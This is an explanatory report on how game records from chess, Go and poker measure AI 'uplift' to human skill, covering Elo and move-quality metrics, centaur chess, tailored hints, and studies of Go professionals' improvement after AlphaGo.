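# What Game-Playing Communities Reveal About AI Uplift to Ordinary Human Skill

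## What is AI uplift, and how can games measure it?

AI uplift is how much access to an AI system improves what a person can do, compared with what that person, or a similar one, could do without it. The term is common in safety testing, where AI developers and governments want to know whether a chatbot makes an untrained person better at tasks such as growing a virus or breaking into a computer network. Programs have been stronger than human players at chess, Go, poker and backgammon for years, and there are records of many games that people played before and after those programs appeared. Researchers can therefore use these games to study how superior machines affect human skill over decades.

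The definition of uplift depends on a comparison. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an uplift study as one that compares people using AI with a relevant baseline, such as people with internet access but no AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express this as a ratio, dividing the performance of the human with AI by the performance of the human alone. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If the person alone scores zero, the ratio is infinite, which they take as a sign that the AI has made something newly possible. They also call for measuring the AI alone, because a person who does well with AI may only be passing on the model's answer.

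AI uplift can be zero or negative, although the word "uplift" implies improvement. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the term a misnomer because some uplift studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect", but "uplift" remains in common use.

Uplift also comes in two kinds. Assisted performance is how well a person does while the AI is available, and retained skill is how well the person does alone after using the AI or studying with it. The two can differ widely. In an invented example, a club player normally scores five points in ten games against opponents of a certain standard. On Saturday she copies a chess program's moves against such opponents and wins all ten games, a ratio of 2. On Sunday she plays ten opponents of the same standard without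 the program and scores five and a half points, a ratio of 1.1, and the extra half point could easily be luck. The program alone would also have won all ten games on Saturday, so her own skill added nothing to that result.

Experiments with real people find a milder version of this. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave 111 people an endgame puzzle in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, and a chatbot they had supplied with the best move. Another 100 people played the same puzzle without help. The assisted group finished with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, against 21.52 for the unassisted group. Everyone then played two related puzzles alone, and the assisted group's lead shrank to a quarter of a disc, too small to distinguish from zero. People who often asked the chatbot directly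 for a move tended to finish with more discs on the assisted puzzle but fewer on the puzzles they played alone.

The two kinds of uplift can move in opposite directions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised scores in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. AI use does not always reduce later performance, however. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that part of the gain persisted in a follow-up exercise without AI, with no sign of harm. That exercise came immediately after the main task and did not require solving a new problem with the same skills, so the paper uses the term "carry over" and avoids the word "learning". Experimenters cannot safely infer retained skill from assisted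 scores. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that predictions based on assisted scores were too high.

### Engines and solvers

An engine is a program that picks and evaluates moves in games such as chess or Go. Broadly, it looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and chooses the move that leaves it best off against good replies. Chess has far too many positions for any machine to follow every line to the end, so an engine's strength depends on how well it scores unfinished positions and which lines it drops. According to *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociological study of professional chess, a grandmaster may calculate 100 positions on a turn and a machine more than 10 million. For decades, programmers and chess masters wrote the scoring rules by hand. AlphaZero,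 which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned its own by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

Stockfish is a free chess engine that, according to its developers, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. They released a new version, Stockfish 19, in September 2026.

Poker needs a different tool because players cannot see each other's cards. A player who always bet strong hands and never bluffed would give those hands away. A solver is a program that computes a strategy no opponent can exploit by much, and that strategy usually mixes actions in set proportions. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last round and a player bets 100 more, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance at 200, so calling breaks even when exactly one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent can exploit more frequent bluffing by always calling, and less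 frequent bluffing by always folding. Solvers find such balances across a whole hand, typically by playing against themselves many times and shifting towards the actions that would have won more chips.

Machines passed the best humans at different times in the four games.

| Game | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Early to mid-1990s | TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, learned by self-play and reached the level of the best human players |
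| Chess | 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match |
| Go | March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players |
| Poker, two players | January 2017 | Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em |
| Poker, six players | 2019 | Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at the same game |

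Some of these dates are firmer than others. Dice decide many backgammon games, so no single match could show that programs had surpassed the best human players. In chess, Deep Blue won largely by calculation, and Anicker describes a long period afterwards in which human strategic judgement could still improve an engine's play. By 2017 human intervention could only make an engine play worse, and today, he writes, no elite player could hope to win a single game against the best engine.

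### The Elo rating

The older yardstick of human strength is the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number that organisations compute from a player's results against other rated players. The difference between two ratings predicts a score. If a player leads an opponent by *d* points, the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

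E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. National bodies such as the Irish Chess Union use this curve, as the ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae* sets out. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table that closely matches it. The table gives 0.76 for any lead from 198 to 206 points, and 0.92 at 400 points, where the formula gives 0.91.

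After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and expected scores. FIDE sets K at 20 for most established players under 2400 and at 10 for those who have reached 2400. A player rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1800. With K at 20, she gains about 15 points (20 × 0.76) if she wins and drops about 5 if she loses.

Elo ratings are awkward for measuring uplift because they reflect only differences among the people (or programs) who play each other. If everyone improves equally, nobody's rating need change. For the same reason, ratings from separate pools can't be compared. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the previous version of Stockfish between 3553 and 3665, depending on the time allowed for moves, but those ratings come from games among engines, so subtracting a grandmaster's FIDE rating from them yields no meaningful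 number. Dividing one rating by another is also meaningless, because the scale is arbitrary, according to FIDE. The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend therefore works for scores but not for Elo ratings.

Ratings are also unreliable for extreme scores. FIDE's table converts a tournament score into a rating difference, but that difference is indeterminate for a perfect score, so the federation enters a notional 800 points. The hypothetical club player who won ten games out of ten would have the same results whether she had help from a decent engine or the best in the world.

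### Move quality

The other measure compares each move in a finished game with the move a superhuman engine would have chosen. For Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) takes the program's evaluation of the position after its own best move and subtracts its evaluation after the player's move. A gap of zero means that the player matched the program. Across 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020, the average gap was about 3.5 percentage points of winning chances per move. The median was only 1.7, so a minority of bad errors accounts for much of the average.

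The program that judges the moves has to be much better than the players. Shin and colleagues point out that a program only as strong as a human cannot reliably identify human mistakes. They also prefer their measure to counting how often a player picks the program's first choice, because that count treats a near-miss the same as a blunder.

Chess engines usually report in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, a unit that rolls material, king safety and other features into one number. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes, a centipawn score is not a probability, and the same loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all. The chess site Lichess therefore converts it. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, uses the site's formula, in which *c* is the engine's score for the side to move:

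Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

An even position corresponds to a 50% chance of winning and a one-pawn advantage to about 59%, so a player who gives away that advantage loses about 9 percentage points. A player whose lead shrinks from eight pawns to seven loses about 2 points, going from about 95% to 93%.

Move quality doesn't depend on opponents' ratings, so it can show an improvement shared by a whole population. Comparisons need moves from similar stages of play, because in the Go data the gap was small in the opening, grew in the middle game as the fighting became complicated, and shrank again as the choices ran out. An engine's evaluation of a small error also deserves some caution. *Hallucinations on the Board* left out the 60 of its 325 positions in which the move lost between 10 and 20 points, because human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves,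 frequently for sound practical reasons.

### Why games suit the question

In most kinds of work, people disagree about what counts as doing better. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes uplift as poorly defined and recommends measuring success at many points along a laboratory procedure. A game, by contrast, has a fixed aim and a result. Players or organisers write down every move of a serious chess or Go game, so an engine from 2026 can mark a game from 1970 by the same standard as one from last week. The arrival of strong programs can also be dated. In Go, AlphaGo's match in March 2016 showed people only the program's moves, while open-source programs released in October 2017 also let players see evaluations and expected continuations.

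Official rules forbid players from using a program's help during a game. Tournament results and moves are therefore evidence of the skill players retain without AI, except where someone cheats, and Shin and colleagues mention reports of cheating in both professional Go and chess. Experimenters in other fields can seldom separate assisted from unassisted performance so cleanly. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists, who described control groups with easy access to the AI they were supposed to do without. Trials also tend to be short, and a session of an hour or two provides little evidence of what people can do months later, whereas game records span decades.

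Their weakness is that nobody assigned engines to players at random. The players who study hardest with a program may be the ones who would have improved anyway (self-selection bias). A before-and-after comparison of a whole profession avoids part of that problem, but it also picks up whatever else changed at the same time, such as the growth of online play or a new generation of players.

It also matters whose skill changed. A population's average skill can change, and so can the gap between stronger and weaker players, the level of the best and the level of the weakest. Three players might give up 2, 4 and 6 points of winning chances per move. If each improves by one point, the average loss falls from 4 to 3 and the gap between best and worst stays at 4. If the best player stays at 2 while the other two improve to 3 and 4, the average also falls to 3, but the gap halves to 2. The gap would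 also halve if the best player slipped from 2 to 4 and the others stayed the same, even though no one had improved.

Which of these is relevant depends on the concern. OpenAI's commitment, as Vaccaro and colleagues report it, concerns meaningful help to novices who want to create biological threats, so the bottom of the skill range matters most. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average effect can be near zero while some groups gain or lose a great deal, so a trial that mixed novices with experts could miss a large gain among the novices.

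## How much does an engine help while a game is being played?

During a game, an engine can help a weak player more than a strong one, because anyone who enters all its moves correctly and in time plays at its strength. Suppose that against a certain field of opponents, an engine would score 95%, an expert 50%, and a beginner 5%. If both players copied the engine, they would each score 95%, which is 19 times the beginner's unaided score and 1.9 times the expert's.

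A person adds to an engine's play only if the two together do better than either would alone, a result researchers call synergy. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, points out that studies showing improved human performance do not establish synergy.

### Freestyle chess

In June 2005 the website Playchess.com hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could consult engines, other people or both. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (US rating 1685) and Zackary Stephen (about 1400), won it. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Under the Elo formula, a player rated that far below an opponent would score, on average, about a third of a point in 100 games. With engines on both sides, the amateurs won the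 four-game final 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, and a colleague rated above 2600.

The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or because several engines agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones across engines running on three home computers. They knew how each engine evaluated certain types of position, and they tried to see past the depth at which it stopped searching. Stephen had also tested one of their openings in hundreds of games on the site. In the only decisive game of the final, that preparation lasted until move 17. Later in the game they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because they thought another would force Dobrov to misplace his queen.

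In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov concluded that a good process could outweigh both chess skill and computing power. In his reading, weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer and strong players who used their machines less well.

The tournament is good evidence that people could still improve on an engine in 2005. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* noted that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one machine running without human intervention got that far, and a grandmaster with a lesser machine outclassed it. The evidence that process mattered more than chess skill is weaker, since titled players took most of the quarter-final places and the final was decided by a single win. Cramton and Stephen, though weak at unaided chess, also had a great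 deal of practice at working with engines.

Two years later, a 32-processor machine playing on its own won the qualifier for the sixth freestyle tournament (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It finished sixth in the final, which a husband-and-wife team won with computer help (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Human-machine teams, or "centaurs", consistently took first place in the eight freestyle events between 2005 and 2008.

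That count comes from Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, who simulated such teams without human participants to see what happens as the engine becomes increasingly stronger than its partner. Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, stood in for a human rated about 1900. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, and the table gives its average score per game when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

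| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with another copy of Stockfish as manager (best setting) | 0.50 |
| Team, with a network trained on game results as manager | 0.54 |
| Team, with an "oracle" that simulated how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The deepest-searching Stockfish manager would have scored 0.94 if it could have played its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it managed poorly because it rated each move as though a player of its own strength would finish the game. The trained network was not taught chess, but it had learned from results which partner did better in which positions. The oracle used the opponent's replies in its simulations, so it would not be available in a real game, but it shows what a team could gain in principle.

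The benefit shrank when Shoresh and Loewenstein used stronger versions of Leela. When the gap in strength between the partners was modest, both practical managers still improved on Leela alone. With larger gaps neither did, although the oracle still found moves where Maia's choice was better. A much weaker partner can therefore still make useful suggestions, but it is very hard to tell which ones to accept.

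### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines throughout the game. Their games are therefore an ongoing test of whether a dedicated human can add anything to a modern engine.

Wins have almost disappeared from top-level correspondence chess. *Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator, 2022) reports only one decisive result in the 120 games of the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, apart from forfeits and a clerical error. The 33rd final produced 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 because a former champion died during the event, and ten players shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). By August 2026, players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

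Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, thinks the change was recent, and that until a few years ago he could still win by doing more research than his opponents. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which the engines of the day favoured a line that kept an extra pawn but led to an ending nobody could win. Edwards found a different move that led to a winnable ending, too many moves ahead for the engines to find. He attributes the end of such chances to engines that evaluate positions with neural networks.

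His own title shows how hard it has become to win a game. He drew 14 games and won two, one because of the clerical slip and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. In a third game he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to induce a single pawn advance. The next stage of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules do not allow, and the game ended in a draw.

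These results don't prove that the human contributes nothing. Many experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, and if so, a team slightly better than an engine alone would still draw nearly all its games against other engine users. The finals also have no comparison group of engines playing without people. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments. Nickel organised an event to test a finer scoring system, in which a win counts 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material 3–1, and an even draw 2–2. This system might reveal differences between players that ordinary scoring hides, although material is only a rough guide to who stood better.

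### Hints for a player who must continue alone

Many people get help with only some of their decisions. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studied the smallest case, in which a chess player receives one move and has to finish the game alone. An engine rates a move assuming near-perfect play afterward, but the player may not be able to play that well.

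In a hypothetical game, a player can choose between two moves. Move A wins by force, but only if she then finds three hard moves in a row. She has a 60% chance of finding each one and loses if she misses any, so her chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Move B leads to a simple position that is a draw with best play, but players of her standard win it 55% of the time. An engine would recommend A, but B is the better hint for her unless the engine will also supply the next three moves.

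Narayanan and colleagues express this with two quantities. V(*s*) is the result that a particular kind of player can expect from position *s* when playing on alone. Q(*s*, *a*) is the result the same player can expect after first making move *a*. The gain from a hint is then

Gain = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

The best single hint is the move with the highest expected result (Q) given how the player receiving it will play afterward, and the best time to give it is the position where the gain is largest. An engine instead recommends the move with the highest Q for a near-perfect player.

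To estimate these values, the researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess games to predict how players of a given rating would move and how their games would end. They then simulated hints in 500,000 positions. Hints tailored to the player's rating did better than Stockfish's at every level. The difference was just over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400, who are better at following up an engine's move.

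Next, 20 people recruited through local chess clubs played 600 games. Each person started from 30 positions. In ten the last move was an ordinary human move, in ten it was Stockfish's choice, and in ten it was the tailored hint. The participant then played on at blitz speed against a program that imitated a human of similar strength. People rated below 2000 did significantly better after the tailored hint than after either alternative, and at the lowest level its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 35 percentage points. The strongest players did equally well after the tailored hint and Stockfish's move.

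A typical hint would make far less difference than that. Narayanan and colleagues used only positions in which their model predicted a lead of at least 20 points for the tailored move, because detecting the usual difference might have taken tens of thousands of games. Participants also could not reject the hint, since the move had already been played. The experiment supports the idea that the engine's best move can be the wrong hint for a weaker player, but the simulations are a better guide to how much this usually matters.

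The more often players get help, the better Stockfish's own moves work compared with tailored hints. In simulations of whole games, players rated 800 did better with tailored hints when they received help on up to half their moves. Players rated 2400 did better with them only when they received help on up to about one move in 20. With more frequent help, Stockfish's moves worked better because players increasingly got the follow-up from Stockfish too.

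### Positions that are equal only for an engine

The same problem affects evaluations. A player may see that an engine scores a position as level or slightly better and still be unable to hold it. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, modelled how hard it is to follow an engine's main line. If the best move is better than the second best by *g* centipawns, the model gives the chance of choosing it as

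p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/r))

Here *r* measures how coarse the player's judgement is, and Barthelemy sets it at 100 for a beginner and 10 for an expert. With a gap of 50 centipawns, the beginner chooses correctly 62% of the time and the expert 99%. A player who wants to foresee a whole line has to find the opponent's best moves too. Over eight half-moves with the same gap each time, the beginner has about a 2% chance of getting them all right, and the expert about 95%.

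Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners and intermediate players, the main line was usually too complex across a wide range of evaluations. For experts, it was most difficult when the position was nearly equal. The skill levels are assumptions and the games were between elite players, so the results for beginners are calculated rather than observed.

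*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined how players of ordinary strength fare in 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Park found 16.1 million occurrences of these positions in Lichess games from October 2025. In a typical position, one side scored about two percentage points better than the players' ratings predicted.

That difference is small, but it wasn't random. Positions that favoured White in one group of accounts tended to favour White in a separate group, and the pattern recurred in June 2026. In 71 positions, the same side had an advantage of at least five points, equivalent to about 50 rating points, in both groups. The player on the worse side of those positions also took about two-thirds longer to move.

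Some of these positions may be harder for one side to play. But players choose their openings, so the favoured side may have prepared the line at home, and Park could not separate the two explanations. Either way, a player who enters a position because an engine rates it as level may be accepting a practical disadvantage.

### Unofficial help

Players in casual online games can decide for themselves how much help to get, while in tournaments and experiments the rules decide. In *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Vazquez Nuñez describes teaching at an online Go school from 2020. The school's practice league had no ratings or prizes, but Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. These estimates come from one teacher at one school and are based on suspiciously strong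 games and conversations with students, some of whom confessed privately.

Most of the students who cheated had not planned to. By this account, their main motives were curiosity and laziness. A student would start a normal game, get stuck on a hard move and glance at a second monitor, where the program was often already running. Others wanted to look competent in front of the school, and some played only moves that, by the program's estimate, lost no more than a certain number of points. They generally felt that they were still in charge of their play and that the AI was just a tool.

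Looking up only the hard moves could be an efficient way to cheat, since help matters most where the player would otherwise go wrong. The student also still chooses most of the moves, which may explain why the cheating did not feel like copying.

Organisers of the more prestigious online tournaments during the pandemic used cameras to watch the players. A determined cheat could easily have evaded them, but Vazquez Nuñez thinks the cameras stopped almost all AI use, where threats and fair-play committees had failed. If so, most unofficial use is casual enough for a small obstacle to prevent it, and online games played without cameras or a similar obstacle are therefore weak evidence of what people can do alone.

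## Did professional Go players improve after AlphaGo?

Professional Go players handle the opening much better than they did before superhuman programs became available. There is only weak evidence that they also play the rest of the game better. Both findings concern skill that players retain without a program's help, because professionals are not allowed to consult one during a match.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Professional games average a little over 200 moves. Players usually start in the corners and along the sides, where separate groups of stones have little effect on one another at first. In the middle game, the groups meet and good moves become much harder to find.

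### Seven decades of opening moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using only the first 60 moves of each game. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim had also worked on the smaller study of Korean professionals described earlier. The new study used the same gap in winning chances, this time calculated with KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human. The researchers subtracted the gap from 100 to get a Decision Quality Index, so a move that gives up 3 percentage points scores 97.

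The researchers then estimated how the index changed from year to year, accounting for consistent differences in skill between players so that an influx of talented newcomers would not look like an improvement by everyone. They were surprised to find that the trend was nearly flat from 1950 to 2016. It rose steeply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Ordinary improvement is unlikely to explain such a sudden rise after 66 years of so little progress. Cheating is also unlikely, since the rise began well before the pandemic moved many tournaments online.

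Professionals also began to play new sequences earlier in the game. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the whole sequence new to their database, and subtracted its number from 60 to get a Novelty Index. A game that first departs from every earlier game at move 10 therefore scores 50. The index tends to fall over time because each new game has more earlier games it could repeat, but it jumped after superhuman programs arrived. Openings can become more novel in this sense even while players converge on fewer favourite patterns, because a new sequence may combine familiar patterns in a new order.

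The paper's title suggests that novelty caused the improvement, but the evidence for that is weaker. Before superhuman AI, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which left novel moves only 0.09 points behind. But each game has only one novel move among as many as 60, so the extra improvement of about half a point adds less than 0.01 points to the average move. Nearly all of the measured improvement came from moves that were not novel. Novelty may have helped indirectly by leading to positions that players handled better, and Shin and colleagues leave the cause open.

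### Tests for memorisation

A player could score better on this index by memorising the program's moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues checked whether the improvement also appeared where memorisation alone should not help.

| What they examined | Expected if players had only memorised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total | No improvement | Clear improvement |
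| Quality of moves 21 to 60 | Little or no improvement | Improvement in moves 21 to 50 |
| Quality of replies when the opponent first departs from KataGo's choices | No improvement | Improvement |
| Timing of novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice | No earlier than before | Earlier than before |
| Timing of novel moves, after adding 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the older record | Most of the change disappears | Hardly any difference |

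The test of later moves relies on how quickly Go games diverge. More than half of novel moves came before move 10, and by move 21, 99% of games differed from every earlier game in the database. Shin and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have memorised the right move for a position that had never occurred. The test of replies rests on similar reasoning. If both players are following a memorised sequence and one departs from it, the other has to work out a reply.

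The last test deals with moves that players may have copied from private study with a program, which the database would count as human inventions. To keep such moves from counting as new, the researchers inserted the program's own games at a point in the database just before 2016. They concluded that memorisation could not be the only explanation for the changes. That claim is cautious, but whether the tests support it depends on what Go players memorise.

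### Before and after Leela

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 24,973 games by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. They compared games before and after February 2017, when an update to the program Leela first gave the public access to an engine better than the best humans. They used a later program, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves of each game, 15 by each player, for a total of 749,190 moves.

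Before the update, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards, this loss was 0.756 points smaller, or about 30%. Move quality had been rising by 0.007 points per quarter before the update, and it rose by a further 0.116 points per quarter after it. By the end of 2019, players were about 1.3 points per move ahead of the old trend.

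The slow build-up fits the earlier study of Korean professionals, in which Shin and colleagues compared the period after AlphaGo's match with the period after open-source programs such as Leela Zero appeared in October 2017. Players' moves hardly improved in the first period, even though DeepMind published 50 of AlphaGo's games against itself in May 2017, but they improved clearly in the second. Players could try a different move in Leela Zero and see how the program would respond, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo's published games. Shin and colleagues concluded that people learn more from an AI when they can see the reasoning behind its decisions. However, the more informative programs also came later, so some of the delay may be the time that learning takes.

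South Korea's compulsory military service provides the best evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. Conscripts spend most of their time on base, without a powerful computer, and the professionals among them could play in at most one tournament a month. Shin and colleagues identified players whose service had kept them away from the new programs for at least six months, and found no significant improvement among them. After October 2017, players with access improved by 0.28 percentage points per move more than the conscripts did, over the first 50 moves of a game. Between AlphaGo's match and that date, the difference was 0.08 points and could easily have been chance.

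Military service had no significant effect on the move quality of professionals serving in 2015, before any superhuman program existed. This suggests that service did not harm the later conscripts' play for reasons unrelated to the programs. Conscripts after 2017 also missed conversations and games with colleagues who had studied with the programs, so the comparison captures what players learned from colleagues as well as what they learned at their own computers.

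Choi and colleagues had no records of which players used AI programs, so they compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. Players under 27 improved 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older players. When the researchers split the players into three age groups, the youngest improved 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle group 0.25 points more. Play improved most in games between two young players. Older players used the programs too, so these differences understate the programs' full effect.

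Professionals in China and South Korea also improved significantly more than those in Japan, where players had less exposure to the programs. No AlphaGo match took place in Japan, and the country scored 4 on Google's scale of search interest in AlphaGo, compared with 100 for China and 92 for South Korea.

Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a weaker program with an Elo rating just under 2,000 on a scale where the best humans were at about 3,800. They took this as evidence that players learned from the newer programs' superior moves rather than from having more practice partners. This evidence is modest, because top professionals had little reason to practise against such a weak opponent.

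Both the best and the weakest professionals benefited. Improvement reached 44.8% among the top tenth of players and 49.3% among the bottom two tenths, so the gap between them narrowed. Even the weakest of these players are professionals, so we can infer little about beginners from this result. Karlsson originally overstated the result in an essay, writing that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest of the pre-AI era. According to a correction, he had mistaken a graph's margin of error around the average for the spread among players.

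Players also made fewer mistakes. Choi and colleagues counted an "error" whenever a player's winning chances fell by at least 10 percentage points from one of their moves to the next, and defined a "critical mistake" as the largest such fall in a game. After Leela's release, the number of errors fell by 33.7% and the size of the critical mistake fell by 21.9%.

These figures almost certainly describe the opening alone, although the paper defines the critical mistake as the biggest drop among all the moves in a game. Players made an average of 0.13 errors per game, or about one in every eight games, which is far too few for complete games. In the Korean data, moves up to the 150th lost between 3 and 4 points on average, with a standard deviation above 5, so losses of 10 points were common. The drop in errors is therefore another sign of better openings, and doesn't show that professionals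 blunder less often in the middle game.

All these results could reflect players choosing moves more like the program's, rather than better moves. Professionals did choose Leela Zero's top move more often after 2017. But Shin and colleagues found the same rise in their longer record when they used KataGo to evaluate moves, and game results offer a check that doesn't depend on any program's evaluations. Players under 27 won 53.1% of their games against older opponents in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After allowing for ranking and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated that young players' chances of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to those of older players.

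### Does the improvement stop at move 60?

In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, Vazquez Nuñez, the competitive player and teacher who described the cheating at an online Go school, rejects the conclusion that experts now play better. Vazquez Nuñez argues that all the measured improvement comes before move 60, where players can copy patterns that a program often plays, and that there is none in the later stages that usually decide the game.

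Go players memorise *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner or side, whereas chess players memorise sequences for the entire board because a single change can alter the whole position. Since the corners of a Go board have little influence on each other early on, a player can combine four memorised patterns into a position that nobody has ever seen. Vazquez Nuñez describes a practice game in which, by move 7, the position matched none in a database of 80,000 games, but at move 36 both players were still using moves they had memorised for that part of the board. In a typical tournament game, Vazquez Nuñez expects to make no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60.

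This is a serious problem for the tests of memorisation. By move 21, 99% of games are new, but this means only that the whole-board position is new. When an opponent departs from KataGo's first choice, a player may still reply from memory, because openings often offer more than ten moves of almost equal value and professionals know the standard replies to many of them. For the same reason, a player's own move may be memorised even if it differs from KataGo's choice. Adding a program's games to the database doesn't help much, since 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, a tiny sample of the ways to combine local patterns.

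The tests therefore do not rule out memorisation of local patterns. But players may also have learned more than that, because they still have to choose which pattern suits the rest of the board. In Lantz's interview *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse describes this choice as the main lesson of the programs' openings. A good player may abandon any standard sequence halfway through if a move elsewhere is more valuable, and knowing when to do so takes judgement as well as memory.

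The 71-year study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, so it cannot show whether later play improved. Shin and colleagues stopped there because their earlier work suggested that most learning from AI took place before that point. They had found that the gap between professionals and the program shrank for moves 1 to 50, while results for moves 51 to 140 were almost the same before and after the release of open-source AI.

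Choi and colleagues provide another check by comparing the improvement of younger and older players over progressively longer stretches of the game. Younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older players over moves 1 to 30, but by only 0.050 more over moves 1 to 180. The second figure includes the first 30 moves, and an extra gain confined to those moves would still average 0.034 points per move over all 180. The actual figure of 0.050 therefore implies an extra gain of about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180, a tenth of that in the opening. Some of this probably came from moves 31 to 50, where the Korean professionals also improved.

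The data largely support Vazquez Nuñez on where players improved, but are less clear on whether the middle game has not improved. The figures from Choi and colleagues measure only how much more young players improved than older ones, so they would miss any gain both groups shared. The younger players' better results are also hard to explain by openings alone, since move quality in the first 30 moves accounted for only about a fifth of their extra wins. Better play later in the game might explain some of the rest, but so might young players maturing and older ones declining.

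The way researchers measure quality could also hide some improvement. As in chess, a small mistake lowers a player's chance of winning far more in a close game than in a lopsided one. Vazquez Nuñez illustrates this with *komi*, the points that White receives as compensation for moving second. On an empty board, reducing komi from 7.5 to 6.5 lowered a home computer's estimate of White's chance of winning from 60% to 44%.

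If better openings now keep games close for longer, a middle-game mistake that loses the same number of points of territory would reduce a player's winning chances more than it used to. Players could then have improved without any change in their average loss of winning chances. Researchers could test this by measuring mistakes in points, which KataGo also estimates.

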